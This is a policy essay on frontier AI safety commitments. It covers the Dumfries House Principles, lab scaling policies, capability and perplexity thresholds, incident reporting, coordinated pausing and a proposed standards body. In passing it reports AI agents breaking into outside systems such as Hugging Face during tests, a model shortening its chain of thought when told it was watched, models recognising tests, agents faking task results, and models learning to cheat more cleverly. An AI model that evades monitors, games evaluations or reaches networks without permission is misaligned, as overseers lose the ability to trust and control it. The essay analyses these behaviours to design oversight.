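The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions and published the result. In its announcement, carried in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), Ditchley said it aimed to describe human values and limits against which people can judge later choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

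Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. Several are hopes that few people would dispute, such as using AI to widen access to education and fulfilling work, sharing its benefits fairly, and making it serve people and the environment. The most relevant to a safety agreement are prudence at the frontier, AI that is safe and honest by design, accountability for the powerful, and human responsibility where the stakes are highest. Each of the ten comes with practical implications, such as that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about their health, education, justice or security.

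Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny somebody care or liberty must remain real human decisions, not ceremonial sign-offs. The drafters also named three red lines: biological weapons, AI that replicates itself autonomously, and attacks on critical systems. They left these to an international agreement, which the British government hopes to lead. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), citing The Guardian, adds that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should answer for it. The companies could have promised not to cross the red lines themselves while governments negotiated, but nothing in the reports suggests that they did.

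Accounts differ on how far the companies committed themselves. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped to shape the text, and Thesis9 loosely calls the companies signatories. But Freedom Bunker and Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος* both report that none formally signed. Royal sources told the PA news agency that the companies' work on the draft and their presence at the launch showed voluntary support. Such support is a weak basis for holding a company to anything. The King mentioned robust debate and some disagreement, but the talks were confidential, so the public can't tell which companies resisted which passages.

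Nvidia and OpenAI both support the ten principles, but their executives have spoken differently about slowing down. In September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against a coordinated pause and said that each company is responsible for safe deployment. At the launch George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, spoke of a duty to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress", which implies that a lab should slow down when its safety work falls behind. The principles therefore leave open whether labs should slow down together.

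Thesis9 argues that the text has some value because campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote it against a company that later builds a system that gives people no way to appeal to a human. This is plausible for conduct that the public experiences directly, but it would not help if a company failed to act prudently during an internal test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads an association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

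### What checks on compliance have found

The 2026 texts are too new for anyone to have measured compliance, but there is a record for the older ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights against theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

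A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Some of the sixteen also had no model near the frontier and so had fewer obligations. Given the gaps in public evidence, the researchers sensibly concluded that companies should disclose how they meet a commitment in a form that others can verify. For weight security, that probably means showing the evidence to a trusted assessor, since publishing the details would help thieves.

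The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu were not on its list. A framework with weak limits counts as much as a strict one in this tally. xAI issued a draft on time, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. A California law that took effect in January 2026 now requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and allows fines when they fail to follow them.

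Other disputes were about timing and definitions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Time reported that August that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring its public promises. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Neither company had to admit a breach, because the commitments didn't specify when a report was due or which models needed one.

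Even a promise with an exact number can be useless if nobody outside the lab can check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible within a year. Fortune, citing people familiar with the work, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share.

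The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, eight outside reviewers assessed eight companies on 35 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control or other existential catastrophe.

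Google DeepMind objected that its safety work went well beyond what an earlier edition of the index captured. The grades also depend on the reviewers' judgement, and the organisation that commissions the grades has a position on what labs should do. Companies that publish little or ignore the survey lose marks, whatever they do in private. This may be particularly unfair to Chinese developers, who work under different disclosure rules and customs.

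Events since then raise a more serious doubt about both exercises. OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared the top grade in the index, were also the labs whose models broke into outside organisations in 2026. High marks for disclosure did not mean that a lab could contain the models it was testing. Companies that disclose a lot are also more likely to disclose their accidents, so a low-scoring lab could have had a similar failure that nobody heard of. Still, an agreement that measured compliance mainly by counting published documents would have given both labs good marks just before the break-ins.

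### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies changed some promises because they decided they could not keep them alone. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first well-known safety framework, and promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. This pledge was less unconditional than people often say, because by October 2024 the policy included a note that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then admit the overall danger and press the government to act.

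Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer hold back a model for lack of safeguards if the company had no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic cited competition, and also argued that evaluations often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without outside help. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

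OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that year that its adoption of the planned measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

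Game theory supports conditional clauses like these, because a lab that holds back whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to hold back too. But each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. If OpenAI relaxes a safeguard because of a reckless competitor, a third lab can cite OpenAI's decision and relax its own. Even if each lab stayed a little stricter than the one it was reacting to, the standard would still drift down towards that of the least careful developer. A shared body that established whether a rival had released a dangerous system, and with what safeguards, would make these clauses much harder to abuse.

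Anthropic's new condition has the same weakness as OpenAI's Charter. It makes sense to ask the most of a lab with a clear lead, because that lab loses the least by waiting. But if three labs are within a few months of each other, each can honestly conclude that it has no significant lead, and none has to stop.

Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 went beyond what its new policy required, but competitors could not have counted on it from the policy alone.

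### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The most encouraging precedent is a small exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the early summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models through the ordinary developer interface, with some outer safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. It found that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as Anthropic's own Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated requests involving drugs, weapons and attacks. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

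OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at obeying a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but somewhat worse than OpenAI's o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On questions likely to make a model invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often and made more mistakes.

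The rankings should be treated with caution because each lab chose its own tests and knew its own models better, and artificial scenarios may not predict behaviour in real use. No independent evaluator took part. The exercise covered only models already on sale, so it would not have revealed what either lab was running internally. But each company published some results that favoured its competitor, and each let the competitor publish unfavourable results about its own products. They did this without waiting for a treaty, a regulator or agreement on thresholds.

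It also depended on goodwill. According to Wired, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in early August, a few weeks before publication, accusing OpenAI of breaching the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. A permanent scheme would need to guarantee that access in writing, so that a commercial dispute couldn't end the testing.

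## Writing the obligations: thresholds, safeguards, reporting and pauses

Each lab in that exchange chose its own tests, and no result would have required either to hold back a model. The parties to an agreement have to decide before any testing which results would require a lab to do so. They must also decide which companies to cover, what evidence a lab must provide, what it must report and show to outsiders, and how a lab that has paused may resume.

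### Which companies and models to cover

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest threshold to apply in advance, because a developer has to plan and pay for its computing before training starts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *The FRONTIER Act*, in the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

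Compute thresholds go out of date, as LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a Californian policy report. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the compute, and obligations that start at 10^26 would not apply.

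Thresholds based on company size select firms that can afford lawyers and auditors. The FRONTIER Act adds duties for developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, including a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, roughly five companies, must also retain a licensed organisation for continuing assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the bill closes a gap in an earlier draft, which set thresholds by revenue alone and would have let a well-funded lab with no sales train frontier models without any obligation.

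Measured capability is the threshold most closely tied to danger, but a lab learns it only after much of the training is over. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed starting with a compute threshold, reviewing the criteria at least once a year and moving to capability later, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* defines frontier models by both training volume and capability. A sensible agreement would cover a company once it crosses a compute or spending threshold, whichever comes first, and base the extent of its duties on capability. Those duties should begin with training and internal use, since the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

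### Three labs, three thresholds

The leading labs' frameworks already contain capability thresholds, but the thresholds don't match. Automated AI research is the best risk to compare, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a threshold for it.

| Framework | Threshold for automated AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "Critical" level | A superhuman AI research agent, or a generation of model progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
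| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI use that makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates; at a higher level, full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger security for model weights, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, within one year | Public risk reports; a hold only if Anthropic has a significant lead |

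If AI tripled the pace of progress at all three labs, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold of a doubling. Google DeepMind probably would have too, depending on what it considers substantial. OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold increase that defines its Critical level, unless it also had a superhuman research agent. The baselines differ as well. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's threshold, because METR measured well-specified tasks and compared them with 2025, not with the average from 2018 to 2024.

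The policies would be harder to compare on cyber attacks, because Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for them, while the other two companies' policies did. A common text would therefore need one list of dangers, one baseline and one method of measurement for each. The parties could start with the strictest existing wording for each danger, which at least one lab has already accepted.

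### Perplexity as a common measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a single yardstick on 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. To score the model, an evaluator takes text that it did not see in training, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that really came next, and averages over all N tokens:

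log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (around 50%), though he doesn't know what they will be.

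OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. But Reuters observed that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

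Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which an employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out. Much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, and perplexity captures this while a compute limit misses it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* includes this remark and also the most damaging objection. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although almost three years separated them. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining, largely from teaching models to reason at length, and a perplexity limit would have captured almost none of it.

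Pachocki acknowledges this gap and says labs use different test data and training mixtures. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Microsoft's AI chief said labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Part of that problem is solvable. An evaluator can average over bytes of text rather than tokens, since labs divide text into tokens differently, and an independent body could test every lab's models on the same secret text.

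A limit based on perplexity would also give a lab near it a reason to make its model look less capable, whereas labs try to score well on most benchmarks. The lab could shift effort from pretraining to reasoning, which makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity would therefore work better as an early warning, which obliges a lab to run fuller tests, than as the limit itself.

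### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer should have to show that particular safeguards work. A reasonable minimum would include protecting the model's weights from theft, monitoring during training and internal use, misuse filters that outsiders have tried to defeat, and a shutdown procedure that staff have rehearsed. Control evaluations, the only candidate for a common standard that OpenAI named in 2025, would provide some of the evidence that these safeguards work.

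Such evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers present an affirmative safety case at formal checkpoints before each new stage. An affirmative case must show that the model is safe, which is much harder than reporting that tests found no danger, especially when the tests are weak.

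OpenAI's leaders want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. An agreement could measure this by having evaluators plant 100 known violations in a model's work and requiring the monitor to catch at least 95. Evaluators would have to tell the model about the monitor, because this changes its behaviour. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a much shorter chain of thought when testers told it that someone was reading it.

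Written arguments are easy to manipulate. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write requirements for them that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for Californian law alongside its own scaling policy, which suggests to him that a company can keep one document for the regulator and another that it actually follows. Pachocki suggests that labs jointly red-team safety cases, with critics trying to break the argument. This would make manipulation harder, but the critics would need access to the underlying test results as well as the finished document.

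### Reporting an incident

Anthropic's June proposal would give developers 15 days to report a serious security incident, which is too slow for an incident still in progress. OpenAI's responders traced an alarm to the ExploitGym tests on 27 June 2026, so a 15-day limit starting then would have expired on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. For the worst cases, the European code of practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. An agreement could require a brief report within two days and a full account later.

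A reporting deadline would have been useless if the June alarm had not counted as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the language of a 2022 American law on cyber attacks against infrastructure. Four years after that law passed, officials still had not settled how to define an incident that companies must report.

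Drafters can avoid much of this trouble by listing events that staff can recognise without judging how serious they are. Examples include an agent reaching a network it had no permission to use, an agent gaining administrator rights, and the discovery that a required monitor was off. Such a list would have required OpenAI to report the agent it saw on the internet in late May, more than a month before the break-in. A longer list brings more false alarms. Companies will also hide near misses if reporting one brings an automatic penalty, so the penalty should fall on late or missing reports.

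### What outsiders may see

A lab's reports are more useful if someone can check them against its records. In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier lab to give embedded evaluators continuing access to its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Their access would let them check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, as he wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

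Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the idea, but Mowshowitz says that neither has given evaluators full employee-like access. Even a well-meaning lab has trade secrets to protect, and access takes effort to manage. A written minimum would therefore be more useful than the general phrase "employee-like access". It could include all test results, including those from failed runs, a list of internal models and their uses, monitoring logs, and private conversations with staff. The evaluators would also need the right to report a breach without the lab's permission. Their independence also depends on who employs them, which is a separate problem.

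Evaluators should see schedules too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that its six-week delay happened, since only the company had seen the original November date. Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule moved. If labs gave evaluators their planned training dates in advance, evaluators could easily check a claimed delay.

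### What the labs propose to slow or stop

Amodei's September essay set out three steps towards pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. First, labs would accept embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over much of the internet. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if labs used them for alignment.

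In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, mandatory outside testing, and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. To limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. An agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would also set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values for these thresholds.

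Pachocki had called for shared triggers in September, in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common until shared standards existed, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. He also wanted laws or international agreements to set minimum safety bars, which auditors or government agencies could check before a lab scaled further or released a model, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, understood him to mean that OpenAI would hold back scaling on its own where necessary, but could not solve the problem alone.

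In OpenAI's memo of 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went beyond Pachocki's monitoring test. They argued for a limit on superintelligence because even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They accepted that applying any such standard would take judgement. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference from Amodei's plan is that he wants the law to decide, while OpenAI relies on an agreement among labs and gives governments no specific role.

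| Proposal | What triggers it | Who judges | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, waiting period | A model with significantly greater capabilities | An agency may lengthen the wait | Use of that model to improve later frontier models, for 60 to 90 days; safety work continues |
| Amodei, pacing | A capability threshold passed without matching safety improvements | A qualified agency | Training or deployment |
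| Pachocki, November | A common limit on perplexity and other measures | Nobody named | Development past the limit, until monitoring reaches a milestone |
| Altman and Brockman | Successive capability thresholds, and a ceiling relative to people | Nobody named | Progress without proven safeguards, or above the ceiling |

The waiting period is the most specific of these. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The effect is modest partly because a lab can keep using its previous AI model during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four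 weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining attracted far more attention, but in the group's model it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown. He also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a lab could divide a large advance into several small ones and argue that none was significant. The exemption for safety work is another loophole, because the company itself decides which research counts as safety, as Tech Trenches points out about the 14-day rule. Olle Häggström objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14 days is hopelessly short. If there were six more generations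 of Claude, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days.

### Coordinated pausing

Neither company has published a procedure for what other labs should do when one of them finds a dangerous capability. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
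3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of a pause scheme. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to do so. Developers could instead agree on the conditions for a pause. They could also hire one auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

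The labs' pauses in 2026 resembled the voluntary version, except that rivals had no duty to respond. Pachocki's November proposal is closest to a collective agreement, and Amodei's second essay is closest to a legal requirement. A collective agreement is quicker to set up than a law, but it exposes its members to competition law, which Alaga and Schuett saw as a leading obstacle.

The scheme also gives developers a reason not to look for danger, because a lab that tests thoroughly is more likely to have to stop its own work than one that tests badly. Giving notice can reveal to rivals, and perhaps thieves, that a powerful model exists. A pause among members also does not slow companies outside the scheme. These objections are reasons not to leave tests to each lab's discretion, and to have notices name the type of capability without explaining how to reproduce it.

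Someone also needs the power to start a pause. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes giving it to both leaders and technical staff. If competing labs had adopted this rule, the engineers who saw the alarms at OpenAI could have stopped the tests without first persuading a manager.

### A failed test, day by day

Suppose three labs agree on a test in which a model tries to take over 40 simulated company networks. If the model takes over more than 8, it fails and its lab must pause. To resume, the lab must show that outside attackers can get past its safeguards in no more than 1 of 40 attempts. These numbers are illustrative.

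| Day | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its new model takes over 11 networks. Lab A stops training and using it. | Is training a similar model | Is several months behind |
| 2 | Notifies a standards body, which tells the others | Tests its latest version, which takes over 9, and pauses | Scores 3 and continues, with a new test every two weeks |
| 3–35 | Adds monitoring and misuse filters, and improves security | Does the same, using some of Lab A's work | Keeps training |
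| 36 | Fails the retest: attackers succeed 3 times | Still paused | Scores 6 |
| 50 | Passes with 1 success, and resumes | Passes and resumes a week later | Scores 9 and pauses |
| 57 | Releases the model to a small group, then more widely | Prepares its own release | Adopts the others' repairs |

The model can still attack networks on day 50, but people now have more trouble making it do so, and the lab is more likely to notice if it tries. If the danger came from the model's own aims, the retest would need to examine its behaviour as well as its filters.

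Lab C gains 50 days on Lab A. The five-step scheme would require Lab C to pause related work on day 2, which would protect Lab A's lead but delay Lab C because of a danger it hasn't yet created. The looser rule seems fairer, and Lab C still can't pass the threshold without making the same repairs. But the looser rule gives Lab A more reason to avoid failing.

Lab A could postpone day 0 by testing late, or by giving the model too little time and too few tools to show what it can do. An agreement can limit this by fixing test dates in advance and letting evaluators choose the tools. Lab A could also repeat a test until the model passed. If a model that should fail has a 30% chance of passing by luck, five attempts give it an 83% chance of at least one pass. Labs should therefore have to register each attempt beforehand and report them all.

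If every lab has to pause when one reports a failure, a lab could also exploit the rule more subtly by delaying its report. Lab A could finish training before announcing a failure it had suspected for weeks, which would stop its rivals in the middle of their own runs. Lab A would lose some sales, but its rivals would lose training time. Records of earlier tests would expose the delay if evaluators could see them.

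Repairs can also teach a model to pass tests without making it safer. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, warned in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Using new tasks for each retest makes memorised answers less useful, but it doesn't help if the model can tell when it is being tested.

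The agreement must also specify what happens if the evaluators haven't finished by day 50. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises one proposed framework in which CAISI must test models before release but can't block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then have almost no effect. If developers instead had to wait for the evaluator to finish, a slow one could delay a release for months. Third Way suggests that any decision to block a release should have a time limit and be reversible. If a model has already failed an agreed test, it is safer to keep the pause in place past the deadline and require the evaluator to justify each extension.

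### How far to trust the tests

These obligations depend on somebody being able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and there is good reason to doubt that anyone can. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its system card reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests meant to rule out dangerous autonomy in AI research. The company relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own employees, who judged whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Pachocki argues that it is normal for models to outgrow benchmarks, since they had largely saturated GPT-3-era benchmarks by the time of GPT-4.

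A high score can also be misleading. Some agents in ExploitGym produced answers without doing the tasks, so taking their results at face value would have overstated their skill.

The worst problem is that models recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra could recognise a test about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours, and the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens half the time. Evaluators would see it misbehave in 2% of their tests, so it would pass if the limit were 3%, even though its real rate is above that.

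Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Lifland would avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the compute that labs use for AI research instead of blocking models at capability thresholds. Enforcing such a cap wouldn't require judging what a model can do. But the cap would slow harmless research, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it. Amodei prefers thresholds to caps.

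LawAI answers the general objection by arguing that most things the law regulates vary continuously, and governments set thresholds for them anyway. This is right about precision, since a line at 8 networks out of 40 can be useful even if nothing changes sharply there. It doesn't help when the measurement is wrong, which calls for a rule for cases of doubt. Anthropic set a precedent in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons.

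An agreement could adopt the same default and treat the two results of a test differently. A model that fails by taking over 11 networks has shown that it can, unless it cheated, and a false alarm delays the lab by a few weeks. A model that takes over none may be weak, but it may also have been given poor tools by the evaluators or have recognised the test. A failure should therefore be enough to stop a lab, while a pass should be only one part of the case for letting it continue.

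## Setting up a body to write and audit the standards

If labs agree to stop when a model fails a test, somebody still has to choose the test, run it and rule on disputed results. The leading proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry largely funds and runs, which sets rules for its members and can discipline them.

The labs also have a commercial reason to want such a body. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar suspension, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government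 had vetted. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) noted that Anthropic had no rules or protocol to follow in negotiating the models' return. A standing body could at least tell a lab in advance what it has to show.

### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman three weeks later. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale computing. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source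 developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority.

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. Developers of frontier-class models would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff, keep their systems secure and fund safety research.

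Testing would start as a voluntary step before release and cover cyber attacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. At first the body would write the tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would develop its own secret tests, so that labs couldn't train their models to pass them. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

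Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if it judged one necessary. This is the proposal's most important and least developed power, since he did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would vote on it or which work would stop.

The testing rule has two weaknesses. Labs would share models "up to 30 days" before release, which sets a maximum but no minimum, so a lab could comply by sharing a model two days before launch. Sharing also starts too late. Biometric Update points out that all the agents that reached Hugging Face and other outside systems in 2026 did so during testing, before any customer had the models. A body that saw models only in the last month before release would have missed all of those incidents.

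Hassabis also did not specify how anyone would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the AI safety organisation LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but asked for a clear roadmap to a mandatory system. Without a date or criterion for making the tests compulsory, the labs could go on improving a voluntary procedure indefinitely.

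The proposal still attracted unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Dario Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, a government agency that could block a model from its first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

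Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that within three days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a similar proposal, which the Treasury Secretary had helped to develop. Under the proposal, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would have supervised the new body. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it.

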